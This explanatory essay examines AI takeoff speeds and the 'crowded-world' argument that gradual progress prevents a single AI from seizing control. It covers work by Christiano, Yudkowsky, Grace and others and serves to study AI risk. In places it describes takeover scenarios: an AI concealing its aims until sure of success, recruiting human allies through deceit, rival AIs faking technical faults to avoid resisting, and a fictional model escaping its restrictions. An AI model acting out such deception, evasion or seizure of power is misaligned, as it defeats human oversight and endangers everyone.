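# Continuous takeoff and the crowded-world argument against takeover by a single AI

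## Takeoff, continuity and decisive advantage: the terms of the debate

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) use *takeoff* to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. They disagree about how long that period would last, whether progress would be smooth, and how many developers would go through it at the same time. The answers bear on an old worry in AI safety, that a single AI system could seize control of the world. The crowded-world argument against this worry is that if capability rises gradually, any AI dangerous enough to attempt a takeover will face other AIs nearly as capable and defences already in place, and so cannot take over alone. Judging this argument requires clear terms, because writers on the subject have often used the same words for different things.

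### Speed, continuity and distribution

The speed of a takeoff is how long it takes in calendar time. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by speed. According to Kokotajlo's summary in a note for the research group AI Impacts, Bostrom's slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

Any such figure depends on the starting point. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), Tom Davidson, who built an economic model of takeoff, gave a 50% chance that AI would go from being able to do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to being able to do all of them in less than three years. He gave about a 10% chance that this would take less than three months, but flagged that number as especially shaky. When he measured from 20% to 100% of the work of AI research instead,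 his probability of a takeoff in under three years fell to about 30%, because he expects AI research to be automated earlier than the rest of the economy and the measured period therefore starts sooner.

A takeoff is continuous if it has no large jumps in capability, so that slightly lower levels come before each new one. A continuous takeoff can still be over quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares Davidson's forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is only a little higher or lower than the points a millimetre away.

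Progress can be very fast and still be continuous. Suppose, for illustration, that the best system's score on some ideal measure of capability doubled every month. It would improve by about 2.3% a day, which is hardly a jump, but about 4,000-fold over a year. A rival one month behind would have half the leader's score, and a rival six months behind would have a sixty-fourth of it.

*Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, also treats speed and continuity as separate, but it describes continuity as a measure of surprise. This is close to the absence of jumps but not identical, because even a smooth curve can surprise people who were watching the wrong quantity.

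Distribution is about how many actors share the progress. The extremes are what CeSIA calls a unipolar outcome, in which a single project pulls far ahead of the rest of the world combined, and a multipolar outcome, in which many projects advance at about the same level.

The three properties can occur in more combinations than the usual labels "fast" and "slow" suggest. CeSIA gives the years between the language models GPT-3 and GPT-4 as an example of slow, continuous progress. That progress was also fairly well distributed, because rival laboratories quickly picked up one another's techniques. A takeoff could also be slow but discontinuous, with a decade of modest gains followed by an unforeseen training method that makes the previous year's systems obsolete overnight. In the classic nightmare scenario, which is fast, discontinuous and concentrated, a system that is a passable research assistant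 on Monday rewrites its own software, and by Wednesday no one can catch up with it.

A takeoff that is both continuous and concentrated is a more serious problem for the crowded-world argument, because continuous progress by one developer does not ensure that others are close behind. A laboratory could get somewhat ahead, use its better AI to do better research, and widen its lead month after month without any sudden jump in its own progress.

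Progress could also be gradual up to somewhere near human level and abrupt afterwards. *Soft-hard takeoff*, an entry in Issa Rice's personal wiki, Issawiki, collects remarks on this mixed case, including one by the technologist Eric Drexler. Drexler thought that any fast takeoff would probably come when a slow one was already well advanced.

### Decisive advantage and takeover

Bostrom also introduced the term *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a lead in technology and other means large enough to achieve complete world domination. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting on the blog Planned Obsolescence, describes it more plainly as the ability to impose one's will on everyone else. She reasons that a six-month lead in AI probably gives the leader a decisive advantage if it produces weapons centuries ahead of everyone else's, but almost certainly does not if it produces only six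 months of ordinary product improvement.

Historical examples of a small actor beating everyone else unaided are hard to find, and neither of the two debated in the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), a post in an online reading group on Bostrom's book, quite fits. One reader proposed the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where Cortés and Pizarro each brought down an empire with a few hundred men. Others answered that the Spaniards were helped by imported disease and by local rebels who joined them in large numbers. The same reader also suggested the United States in the first year of the atomic bomb. A sceptic replied that the Soviet Union had recently survived the loss of much of its territory and industry, and would probably have survived the loss of a few cities as well. Katja Grace, who ran the group, added that the United States was already a large part of the world, and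 that a small group would have found the same route hard.

The holder of a decisive advantage may choose not to use it, and may be a government or company whose AI systems follow its instructions. *Unilateral takeover* is narrower. It means that one AI system, or copies of it acting together, seizes lasting control against everyone else's opposition. A developer can run thousands of copies of the same model, and these count as one actor when they share a plan.

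The definition is less clear when the AI has human help. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who wrote the AI Impacts note, pointed out in the comments under Grace's post that an AI bent on conquest could find local allies, just as the Spaniards did. It might advise one side in a world war on strategy and end up in charge when the war ends. The more human help an AI can get through persuasion, payment or deceit, the smaller the advantage it needs of its own.

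A sound crowded-world argument would make unilateral takeover unlikely, but it would not rule out two other bad outcomes. Many AI systems, built by different developers, could combine against humanity, so the crowd of near-equals that was supposed to protect people would endanger them. Or, without anyone seizing power, firms and governments could hand one decision after another to AI systems because their competitors had done so, until people had no practical way to take the decisions back.

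### From Good to Bostrom

The debate over takeoff begins with the British mathematician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, usually dated to 1965, Good (1966) began by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, it could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reprints this passage, which made the paper famous.

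The argument starts from a machine that already outperforms every human at everything. It doesn't specify how fast the explosion would be, how many participants it would have, or what slightly weaker machines would already have done to the world by then. Most of the later dispute has been about these three questions.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects a long exchange of blog posts from late 2008 in which the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the question of participants. ("Foom" is slang for very rapid self-improvement.) Hanson began with an imaginary firm, UberTool, whose tools are good for improving one another. The firm keeps its improvements to itself and emerges only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even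 a tiny chance.

Hanson then offered the closest real case he knew. Douglas Engelbart understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. He led a team devoted to doing so, and in 1968 he gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson explained this by arguing that useful tools take thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AIs, or a single AI, would be any different.

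Yudkowsky's answer was recursion, by which he meant how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own further improvement. He thought this largely explained why human brains took over the planet and Engelbart's team did not. On this view, an AI that redesigns its own mind would turn its output into further improvement much faster than engineers with better software.

They also had very different timescales in mind. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson pictured something like the Industrial Revolution, with inventions piling up over decades or longer, whereas Yudkowsky expected a process lasting between a few hours and a few years. But much of the argument was over how widely progress would be spread. When Hanson listed the factors that let one competitor pull far ahead of the others, Yudkowsky objected to his title and said the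 subject was really "Local vs. Global Takeoff".

Bostrom's 2014 book developed these arguments systematically and argued that a faster takeoff makes it more likely that one project gains a decisive strategic advantage. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend), accepted that link in a comment under Grace's post, which also gave a brief early version of the crowded-world argument. He wrote that very fast changes in capability could well produce such an advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise, but he doubted that the world would be surprised. He thought a sufficiently sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict with the world at the time, because it was completely unprepared, but he would be quite surprised if this were still so once human-level AI looked plausible.

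### Christiano's test, and how slow "slow" is

Four years later, Christiano set out the larger view in his essay "Takeoff speeds" (2018). He argued that the main disagreement was about what the world would look like before a superintelligent AI existed, and less about what such an AI could do. On the fast view as he described it, the world still looks fairly ordinary when somebody builds the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do the full range of human intellectual work), and the builder gains a decisive strategic advantage. Christiano expected weaker AI to have transformed the world by then.

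He proposed using world output to distinguish the two. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete 4-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Similarly, an 8-year doubling should come before a 2-year one. Takeoff is fast if the first 1-year doubling happens with no complete 4-year doubling before it.

The word "complete" matters because every takeoff would pass the test if the intervals could overlap. In a growing economy, any year in which output doubles is also the last year of a 4-year stretch in which output at least doubled. When Kokotajlo applies the test to history, he therefore requires the longer doubling to finish before the shorter one begins.

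Some invented growth figures show where the line falls.

| Growth of world output in successive years (illustrative) | Growth over the four years before the doubling year | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 3%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 25%, 40%, 100% | Output multiplies by about 2.2 | Slow |
| 3%, 3%, 4%, 6%, 10%, 20%, 100% | Output multiplies by about 1.5 | Fast |

On both paths, growth never slows from one year to the next, and output first doubles within a single year in the seventh year. The paths differ in how much of the change comes early. In the "slow" world, only five years pass between 5% growth, which is fast but familiar, and an economy that doubles in a single year.

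World output doubles about every 25 years, by Astral Codex Ten's rough figure, which is a little under 3% growth a year. Doubling in 4 years would take sustained growth of about 19% a year. Whole industries would have to appear, and others collapse, within one term of an elected government. Christiano thought annual growth would probably take years, not months or decades, to rise from 50% to 100%. By Bostrom's definitions that would be a moderate takeoff, since a slow one takes decades or centuries. Cotra makes the same point about technology on Planned Obsolescence, writing that even what forecasters call a slow takeoff leads from automated science to an unrecognisable world within years. The post *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* argues against using the word "slow" and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

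Slow takeoff in this sense is the historical norm. Kokotajlo looked for exceptions, periods in which world output doubled within some number of years without having previously doubled within four times that number. He found two apparent cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture. The Industrial Revolution was not one of them. Output estimates for prehistory are very rough, so these two exceptions deserve less weight than the smooth growth of the better-documented centuries since.

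The test is an imperfect measure of AI progress, since output can lag far behind what AI systems can do, but it exposed a real disagreement. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of a written exchange, Yudkowsky said he was happy to argue that no 4-year doubling would come first. He expected growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI killed everyone. Christiano was less sure of his side than his role in the debate suggests. According to Astral Codex Ten, he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

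There are also positions outside the two camps. Issawiki's *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* compares several, and three of its rows show that a scenario can have some of these properties without others.

| Scenario | Large changes to the world beforehand? | Intelligence explosion? | Sudden jump by one project? | Decisive strategic advantage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's hard takeoff | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
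| Christiano's slow takeoff | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kokotajlo's scenario | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

According to the wiki's note, Kokotajlo has several scenarios in mind and his row needs to be split. It is still the difficult row for the crowded-world argument, because it matches Christiano's in every column before the last. In both rows, AI changes the world in advance, an intelligence explosion takes place, and no project makes a sudden jump. They differ only on whether one project ends up able to dominate the rest.

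## The argument, premise by premise

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, gives one of the fullest short statements of the crowded-world argument, paraphrasing a view he had heard several times before arguing against it. On this view, sudden leaps in technology are very rare, and a single project is very unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined, so AI should develop roughly as the Industrial Revolution did, with many projects growing at once and buying or stealing one another's technology. There will always be other projects and other AIs only slightly less powerful than the leader, the argument goes, and "coalitions will act to counterbalance the technological advantage of the frontrunner".

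This runs together several claims that could fail separately. Written out, they are:

1. Before any AI dangerous enough to attempt a takeover exists, slightly weaker AI exists.
2. Many separate parties hold those weaker systems.
3. Those parties have already used them to strengthen defences and institutions.
4. The dangerous AI's margin over all of them combined is too small for a takeover.
5. Enough of the weaker systems, and of the people who run them, oppose the attempt.

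Therefore a unilateral takeover fails.

The conclusion follows from the last two premises. If the dangerous AI is too weak to beat everyone else combined, and enough of the others resist, it loses. The first three premises support the fourth. The dangerous AI's lead is small if many others have AI that is only slightly weaker, and good defences increase the lead it would need to take over.

For example, someone who is 80% sure that the margin is too small, and 80% sure that enough others would resist if it is, should be 64% sure that a takeover attempt would fail for these reasons. Their probability of a takeover should be below the remaining 36%, because the AI might never try, or might fail for some other reason.

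### Weaker versions first

The reasoning behind the first premise comes mostly from Christiano (2018), who argued in *Takeoff speeds* that it is easier to figure out how to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will get to the worse version first. Before an incredibly intelligent AI, he wrote, "we will probably have a slightly worse AI". He added that this AI would change the world nearly as much, making growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great.

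The crowded-world argument depends heavily on that addition, because it needs earlier systems that are close behind in capability, and a similar design does not guarantee this. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky granted that people can always find some precursor if they look hard enough, but he denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. One of his examples was the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, at the University of Chicago. Its precursor was an almost-critical reactor that existed about an hour earlier.

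Yudkowsky also thought that an AI's incentives could change abruptly while its abilities grew smoothly. An AI that could hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators would have reason to do nothing suspicious, since they would probably catch it, but once it was very certain of hiding everything, it would have reason to attempt a takeover. The operators would then see no small attempt before the large one.

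Christiano gives a partial answer in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He argues that because developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, training selects strongly against systems that hold back. By the time an AI can develop molecular nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale of molecules), people will therefore have seen earlier systems do something slightly less impressive. This is a good reason to expect people to know roughly what AI systems can do, but a weaker reason to expect them to know what the systems are aiming at, because a system can do excellent work on request while concealing its plans. The first premise requires only that people know the systems' abilities, though defenders would want to know their aims as well.

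Without the premise, the best AI in the world could be about as capable as a good office assistant until one laboratory trains a system that can design weapons no human expert understands. Thousands of firms might already own loyal AI assistants of the earlier kind and have used them to secure their networks. Those assistants would all oppose the new system, but they would have no means of stopping it.

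### Many holders and prepared defences

Weaker AI systems protect nobody if only the developer of the dangerous AI has them. The main reasons to expect wider ownership are economic. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (x-risk is short for existential risk), argued that most of an individual's power comes from buying access to what society has already discovered and built. She expects the same to be largely true of AI systems moderately more competent than people. Their work would usually be sold, much as a household sells its labour, and the knowledge it produced would add to society's shared knowledge. Kokotajlo's paraphrase adds theft as a second way for capability to spread.

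Drexler described an especially crowded version of this future in his report *Reframing Superintelligence*. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review Reframing Superintelligence* summarises it as a vast ecosystem of superintelligent services that could exist before any superintelligent agents do. One service might be a program that translates better than any human and has no other aims. Many parties could own strong AI of this kind without owning anything that might turn on them. Translation would do little to stop an attack, though, so the ecosystem would also need services that secure networks or detect intruders.

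There is clearly more than one developer at present. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 458* that "a variety of actors in a variety of countries" were building powerful AI at breakneck speed, in competition with one another. He thought commercial and geopolitical rivalry was drowning out concern about what the technology could do to humanity. So the competition that produces near-equals may also leave each of them less time to be careful.

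This premise depends on how many separately trained systems there are, running on hardware that different parties control. The number of users can be a misleading guide to how crowded the world is, because ten thousand companies may rent the same model from one developer. If that model is the dangerous AI, none of them has an independent system to fall back on, and the developer can cut off their access at any time.

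Suppose a company improves its AI a little every week for three years and releases none of the new versions. Each version has a slightly weaker predecessor, as Christiano expects, but only the company has those predecessors. When the latest version attempts a takeover, the rest of the world has only AI that is three years out of date.

The case for the third premise, that people will have used weaker AI to prepare, starts with how such AI can reduce the danger. Christiano wrote that aligned AI systems could do this without any single decisive act, by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and consuming the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively. Free energy here means easy gains that nobody has taken yet, such as computers with known holes in their software or profitable trades that no one has noticed. If other people's AI systems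 have already closed the holes and made the trades, a new AI has fewer easy gains to use for growth.

People could also learn from failures. According to the essay *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect...*, many alignment problems will already have appeared in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe if takeoff is slow, while in a fast takeoff the risk of takeover never looks much more obvious than it did when the essay was written.

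But people could waste the tools and some of the warning that a gradual rise in AI capability would give them. Christiano himself doubts that they would use the warning well. He recalled that in 2019 he gave humanity about even odds of rising to a new challenge with very large stakes, and that the Covid pandemic had lowered his confidence further. Yudkowsky drew a similar lesson from the pandemic, noting that American drug regulators kept to their leisurely pace and that rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own supply.

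Suppose twenty companies own AI nearly as good as the leader's, but all of them use it for advertising and customer service, and power stations still run the software they ran ten years ago. A small lead over the other AIs is then enough for the dangerous AI to shut down the electricity supply, and with it the data centres where its rivals run, before anyone has used those rivals for defence. It could have done much less with the same lead if the world had prepared.

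### The margin over everyone else

The fourth premise compares the dangerous AI with everyone else at once, including people equipped with AI tools. Grace points out that what counts as "human-level" therefore changes as people's tools improve. An AI agent that made art would work much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one of late 2022, who had image generators.

She also warns against expecting an entity somewhat smarter than a person to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years to build the atomic bomb, even with the help of John von Neumann, who was famous among other scientists for his brilliance.

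Grace thinks the outcome depends heavily on the total ability of the AI systems trying to take over. They would probably fail if their combined ability were slightly greater than von Neumann's, and probably succeed if it matched that of a million present-day human civilisations. Since thousands of copies can count as one actor, comparing one AI with one person doesn't show much about where in this range a real attempt would fall.

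Everyone else's capabilities also don't always add up. Ten teams inspecting power stations can inspect about ten times as many as one team, but in some kinds of work only the best attempt counts. Grace gives the example of mathematical problems graded by difficulty. If several people can solve level 9 problems but nobody can solve a level 10 problem, then society as a whole can't solve one either. The first AI that can is only slightly better than the best human, but it is better at this task than everyone combined.

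The strength of the premise therefore depends on what a takeover would involve. The crowd's numbers give it a large advantage if a takeover mostly requires producing equipment and guarding territory, but they help much less if it depends on one invention that only the leader can make.

Speed may matter too. Grace suggests that people with AI tools could keep up with AI agents on large one-off tasks such as advanced science, where the delay in using a tool hardly matters. She thinks agents might have a substantial advantage in responding to rapidly changing strategic situations. Her point about science favours the crowded-world argument, but an attempted takeover would probably be such a situation, where agents might have the advantage.

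A smooth rise can also leave everyone else too far behind. In the earlier illustration, where the best system's score doubles every month, a rival six months behind has a sixty-fourth of the leader's score. If twenty such rivals all have strong defences and are hostile to the leader, and their scores can simply be added, together they have less than a third of the leader's score. If a lead of that size is enough to win, the takeover succeeds even though nobody's progress ever jumped.

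### Who would resist

A coalition strong enough to stop the dangerous AI must also choose to do so. Christiano gave his reasons for expecting resistance in a dispute with Yudkowsky over whether an AI laboratory should seek overwhelming power in order to impose a limited safety policy. He argued that the same power would let the laboratory dictate a new world order, and that existing states would correctly regard this as a threat to their existence. He thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how hard it would be for an AI developer to take over covertly, and how strongly and effectively governments would respond to the possibility. Christiano was writing about people using AI to seize power, but governments would have at least as much reason to resist an AI acting for itself.

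This optimism about governments seems to conflict with his doubts about preparation. The two are compatible if governments respond better to an identified enemy than to a danger nobody has identified yet. But then resistance depends on somebody noticing the attempt in time, and an AI that stayed hidden until late would face a smaller coalition.

Even AI systems that are not aligned with human interests would have a reason to resist a takeover, because they would lose if a rival with different aims took everything. But they could have options other than fighting.

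Suppose there are ten AIs of nearly equal ability in a world with good defences, and one of them attacks after promising the others a share of what it wins. Seven stand aside, reporting technical faults when their owners order them to help with the defence. The attacker was far too weak to take over against all nine, but now only two are opposing it.

### Trade instead of conquest

The five premises are meant to show that a takeover attempt would fail. A related claim is that an AI without overwhelming power would do better not to try, because it could get more of what it wants through compromise and trade. Fighting destroys resources, and the loser may lose everything. An AI much more productive than people could grow rich by selling its work. It would then have its own reasons to want secure property and enforceable contracts, especially if newer AIs might one day be able to rob it.

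Grace makes a similar point about goals in general. She would like some good romance, and controlling the universe would help with that if it took no effort, but it is so difficult that she never considers it. Taking over is presumably easier for an advanced AI than for her. But it would have to be far easier for a plan that is laughable for almost any human goal to become the AI's best plan for most goals. She regards whether it is easier by that much as an open question.

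The claim depends on how large a share of the world's resources the AI expects to get through trade, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an AI cares only about its expected share, and gets nothing if it attacks and loses. Let *s* be the share it expects from lawful trade, *p* its chance of winning a war, and *c* the fraction of resources that the war would destroy. Attacking gives it a larger expected share only if *p* × (1 − *c*) is greater than *s*. If trade would bring the AI 30% of everything and war would destroy 20%, it should attack only when its chance of winning is above 37.5%. If trade would bring it 0.1% and war would be equally destructive, any chance above 0.125% would be enough.

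This means the crowded-world argument does not require near-equals and good defences to be certain to defeat an attack. They lower *p* and raise *c*, which can make attacking a bad bet even when it might succeed. The argument still needs them, however, because against a world unable to resist, *p* is close to one and *c* close to zero, and trade would have to offer the AI nearly everything to be the better choice.

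The value of *s* could also be very low for the first dangerous AIs. Grace thinks it quite plausible that AI systems at that stage will not receive wages, since their owners don't have to pay them to work. An AI that owns nothing, and whose developer plans to replace it within months, has little to lose by attempting a takeover. The destruction of war also wouldn't do much to deter an AI that valued what it could later build beyond Earth, because everything on Earth would be a tiny part of what it stood to gain.

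Even a lasting compromise could be a poor one for people. In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined the future as a compromise between an AI that wants a great many paperclips and a humanity that wants to flourish. He said that if the AI systems are far more competent than humans, the compromise may not be very favourable to humans, and the result might be "basically all paperclips".

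### What the argument leaves open

Someone can accept all five premises and still expect AI to go very badly. The argument assumes that at least one capable AI has dangerous aims, so it gives no reason to think that developers have solved alignment. Christiano has long argued for gradual takeoff, but he wrote in 2022 that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. He thought this could well look like an abrupt coup, with little opportunity for people to resist.

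Accidents and lesser attacks can also do enormous harm without giving any AI control of the world. An AI too weak to hold power might still be able to cause a long blackout or help someone release a pathogen. Even when objecting to stories in which a single AI overpowers humanity with nanotechnology, Christiano argued that by the time such an AI exists, other AI systems will either have greatly advanced human research or "kill humans in more boring ways". People can also learn from the failures of weaker systems only after those failures have harmed someone.

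The premises also do not rule out many AIs displacing people together, whether or not they coordinate. Grace grants that AI systems could gradually accumulate power as they become more capable, even if no single one could seize it. The AIs could keep blocking one another's attempts at sole control while people made a smaller and smaller share of decisions.

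## Whether AI capability rises without jumps

The first premise of the crowded-world argument is that slightly weaker AI will exist before any AI dangerous enough to attempt a takeover. A large enough jump in capability would make this premise false. AI has a short history, so much of the dispute about jumps concerns older technologies and the evolution of the human brain.

### Jumps in earlier technologies

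Between 2015 and 2020, researchers at AI Impacts searched the history of technology for sudden leaps. Their *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, including the height of buildings, the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the strength of explosives.

AI Impacts measured a jump by how many years of ordinary progress it delivered at once. In its worked example, a trend has been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago. A new development then takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken a hundred years at the old rate, but only five years have passed, so the trend is 95 years ahead of schedule. The researchers recorded every jump of more than ten years and called those of more than a hundred years large. They called a jump robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to be a real break from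 it.

Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 had a large one. Many of these jumps came from sparse or noisy data. Only 12 trends, or 32%, had a jump both large and robust, and ten events accounted for all of them. The ten were the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, the atomic bomb, the long-range Paris Gun of the First World War, the intercontinental missile, and a ceramic that superconducts at an unusually high temperature (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*).

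AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so 32% is at best an upper bound for technologies in general. Still, by Grace's figures, large robust jumps accounted for about 14% of all progress in an average trend. She concluded that they were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

Jumps were much more frequent in measures of a single product feature, such as the size of ships, than in measures of how well a product did its main job. The 16 trends of the first kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the six of the second kind had two in total, neither large. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile, but it was a poor weapon. Perhaps people have usually already made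 the easy gains in whatever they care about most, which leaves few for a sudden leap. Six trends are not many, though, and Grace lists it as an open question whether more effort makes progress smoother.

Some of the jumps came from smooth progress that crossed a threshold. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the fastest ocean liners of the time, but only for a few hundred feet. Over the next 16 years, aircraft gradually gained speed and range. They didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when an aircraft could fly the whole way at about four times the speed of a liner. AI Impacts estimates that the jump in the speed of carrying a bomb across the ocean was equal to 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. Anyone following the range of aircraft could have predicted it.

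The atomic bomb was a more extreme case. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. They used a newly discovered source of energy and needed a critical mass of material to work at all. Yet AI Impacts found no clear jump in how much explosive power a given sum of money could buy. This is a problem for anyone reassured by smooth trends in broad measures of value, because explosive power per dollar would not have shown what mattered about the bomb.

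Two of the 38 trends concern AI, and neither had a jump of more than ten years. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an image-labelling contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012, when there were only two years of earlier results to compare it with. But ten years is a very coarse threshold for AI, since all the progress from AlexNet to ChatGPT took about that long. An AI eight years ahead of the trend would not have counted as a jump in the study, yet it would be far ahead of every rival.

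### Chimpanzees, humans and the missing ingredient

Yudkowsky thinks general intelligence may be more like the nuclear bomb than like chess programs. In a 2008 passage reprinted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, he noted that humans and chimpanzees share 95% of their DNA. He took their difference in ability as a hint that general intelligence has a critical threshold, like "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added".

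Brain size seems to support him. According to Astral Codex Ten, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase produced a somewhat cleverer animal, while the second led to mathematics, guns and spacecraft.

In the 2021 exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky explained the difference by generality. Building a nuclear power station takes physics, chemistry, metallurgy and other fields that our ancestors never practised. Evolution selected human brains for tasks like chipping flint and outwitting other humans, yet the same brains could do all of this too. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so a fairly small change to an ape's brain must have been enough to make it capable in many fields at once. Yudkowsky reasoned that if such a change exists, AI developers could come across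 one too. He regarded the AI systems of 2021 as broad but shallow, and thought the deeper kind of generality might arrive before shallow systems had much effect on the economy.

On the missing-ingredient view, developers could spend years making AI systems larger and get ordinary improvements each time, until one developer discovers something the earlier systems lacked. Similarly, the Wright brothers succeeded by building the first machine that could fly, not a bigger version of one that had failed.

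Besides the Chicago reactor, Yudkowsky gave more recent examples of weaker predecessors that hardly mattered. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, added only a little to earlier AI technology but broke the trend in how well programs played. The first version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was not good enough to replace other methods, but the second was. He also asked where to find the company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas before Amazon and is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon.

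A weaker predecessor can also fail to prompt a reaction. Yudkowsky pointed out that the slightly worse AI may not be the one whose results persuade a company's board to spend $100 million on a larger version. It would then remain a laboratory experiment, and nobody would have used it to prepare for anything. This would satisfy the first premise of the crowded-world argument only in name and leave the others unsupported.

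### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano argues that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for technological ability, and that science was of no use in their surroundings. An easy change that would have made them much better at science could therefore go unmade for millions of years. AI developers want their systems to be useful, so they will look for such improvements and make them as they become possible. For this reason, Christiano expects progress in AI's usefulness to be much smoother.

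Astral Codex Ten compares the chimpanzee case to a company that designs better and better products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. This leap is possible only because the company had neglected something obvious, and firms competing for profit seldom neglect such things for long.

Yudkowsky agreed that generality should rise along a somewhat different curve now that people are trying to build general systems. But he called the rest of Christiano's case an argument from ignorance, because showing that evolution was selecting for something else removes one reason to expect a jump without showing that AI progress will be smooth. He still thought human evolution proves that a small change of design can bring a large gain in general ability.

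That much seems right, but it is evidence that such changes exist, and only weak evidence of how often someone looking for them will find a large one all at once. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thought the example should not be relied on too heavily. He also noted that the step from chimpanzee to human took about seven million years. *Homo erectus*, one of the species in between, probably had language without mathematics and spread over most of the Old World. However, seven million years is about as large a share of the history of animal brains as one year is of the history of AI. Alexander called this comparison very forced, and it is, but if only a year separated chimpanzee-level from human-level AI, it would be hard to prepare the world.

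*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues more generally that technologies tend to improve gradually, because most combine many smaller inventions and usually still work somewhat without some of them. Early guns were in some ways worse than crossbows, and improved over centuries. Progress tends to jump when so few people are working on a problem that one team can make several breakthroughs in a row, as the Wright brothers did, or when a technology cannot work at all until every part is in place, as with a nuclear chain reaction. The first condition no longer applies to AI, which attracts enormous investment. Whether the second applies depends on the nature of intelligence, and the essay leaves that question open.

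In 2021, Christiano put the odds of a fast takeoff at about one in three, which was high for the leading defender of the gradual view. His test for a fast takeoff was based on world output, so these were not his odds of a jump in capability. Output could also grow abruptly without such a jump, either because smooth progress in AI was very rapid or because firms were slow to adopt weaker systems.

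### The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The argument resumed in 2025, when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with anything like present methods, humanity will die out. In a fictional scenario in the book, a company called Galvanic leaves its new model, Sable, to think for sixteen hours overnight. Sable works out how to get around its restrictions, escapes, and eventually disempowers humanity.

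Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that the book's case needs a radical discontinuity but barely defends one. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that humanity will get only one try at aligning a superintelligence. In Collier's view, this assumes that earlier AI systems will be too different to teach people much. If progress is continuous, even if fast, developers can learn from what goes wrong in weaker systems. She added that Yudkowsky had once predicted AI would go from the level of a village idiot to Einstein's in almost no time, but that it had spent plenty of time in between. Yudkowsky had replied to an earlier version of her review that his arguments did not depend on a fast takeoff.

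*Contra Collier on IABIED*, an online response, took his side. It pointed out that, to show that the danger does not require an intelligence explosion, the book describes an AI that cannot improve itself very much until after humanity has lost control. It also compared the situation to an asteroid on course for Earth. People already know a good deal about spacecraft that would help them deflect it, but they would get only one try, because failure would kill them. Likewise, a weak AI that attempts a takeover and fails could teach its developers something useful, but would not give them any experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

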